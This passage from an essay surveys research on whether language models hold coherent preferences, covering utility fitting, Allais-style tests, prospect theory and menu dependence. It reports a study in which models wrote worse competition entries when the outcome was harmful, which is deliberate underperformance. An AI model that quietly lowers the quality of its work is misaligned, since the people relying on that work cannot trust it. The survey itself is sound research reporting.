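The best-known measurements of coherence in AI come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of short descriptions from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers and fitted a utility to each description.

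More capable models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, the chance that three preferences formed a cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. The researchers also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and about uncertain events, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its outcomes shrank as models became more capable. When answering open-ended questions, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

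This supports the idea that capability brings coherence, at least in answers to questions. But a small average gap does not show that a model would avoid the Allais choices, which depend specifically on how it treats certainty. The experiment also couldn't detect dependence on history, because each question stood alone and the model had no earlier offers to remember or risks it had already survived.

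*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer to an Allais test. It compares a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after both are mixed with the same third lottery, and counts a reversal as a violation of independence. However, for these questions the paper instructed the models to act as money-maximizing agents. An agent that follows this instruction should never make the Allais choices, so the test measures whether a model can follow the instruction rather than whether it would make those choices without it.

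Menu dependence has shown up more clearly in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), where models chose between investment portfolios. Most gave nearly complete preferences and favoured portfolios with better chances. Across all the models, the weakest result was on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing other options should not change the ranking of two. The largest violations came from models such as Gemma 4 that tended to pick an option because of its label or position, even when two portfolios were identical, so this result should not be read as regret.

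Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicts how language models take risks, including models that reason step by step before answering. The results depended heavily on the scenario in which he described the choice. Models may have picked up these habits from human writing. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) examines that possibility using currencies called Tenits and Tanas. ChatGPT and Qwen were shown results from loss-averse or gain-seeking people, then chose between a sure amount of one currency and an even chance of ten units of either.

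Even a clear Allais pattern would not settle whether a model violates independence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who in 1986 explained the Allais choices without any violation of independence. On his account, the chooser cannot compare some of the options. A model that made the Allais choices might therefore resemble Thornley's agent more than Allais's prudent investor.

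### From stated choices to actions

A model's stated preferences may also have little to do with what it works for. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the kind of measurement made by Mazeika and colleagues on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used to fit them. The researchers then asked the same models to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

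Other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Further comparisons tested whether anything in a prompt could change the quality of the work.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
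| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better work when urged to, and did worse work for a harmful cause, but they did not try harder for outcomes they had said they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent stated preferences are not evidence that a model has an incentive to bring about the preferred outcomes.

But the experiment measured effort on writing tasks, and an agent can act on a preference without working harder. A purchasing agent that always picks the same supplier shows a preference even if it writes every order equally well. The seven models were also not the most capable of 2026. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat questionnaire answers as a forecast of what an agent will do with a budget and a long task. The answers show that a utility function can summarize a model's other answers to similar questions.

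No one seems to have published an experiment that takes a language model through a money pump. A test for regret must also keep each lottery's chances fixed while changing what the rejected lottery would have paid, and the experiments described above don't do this. Such tests would be cheap to run. Researchers could give an agent a budget that it needs for a later task, let it play Yudkowsky's game, and charge it for moving the switch. They could then repeat the 12:05 choice after deleting the record of the first roll from the agent's memory. An agent like Machina's would leave the switch at B with the record and move it to A without it.
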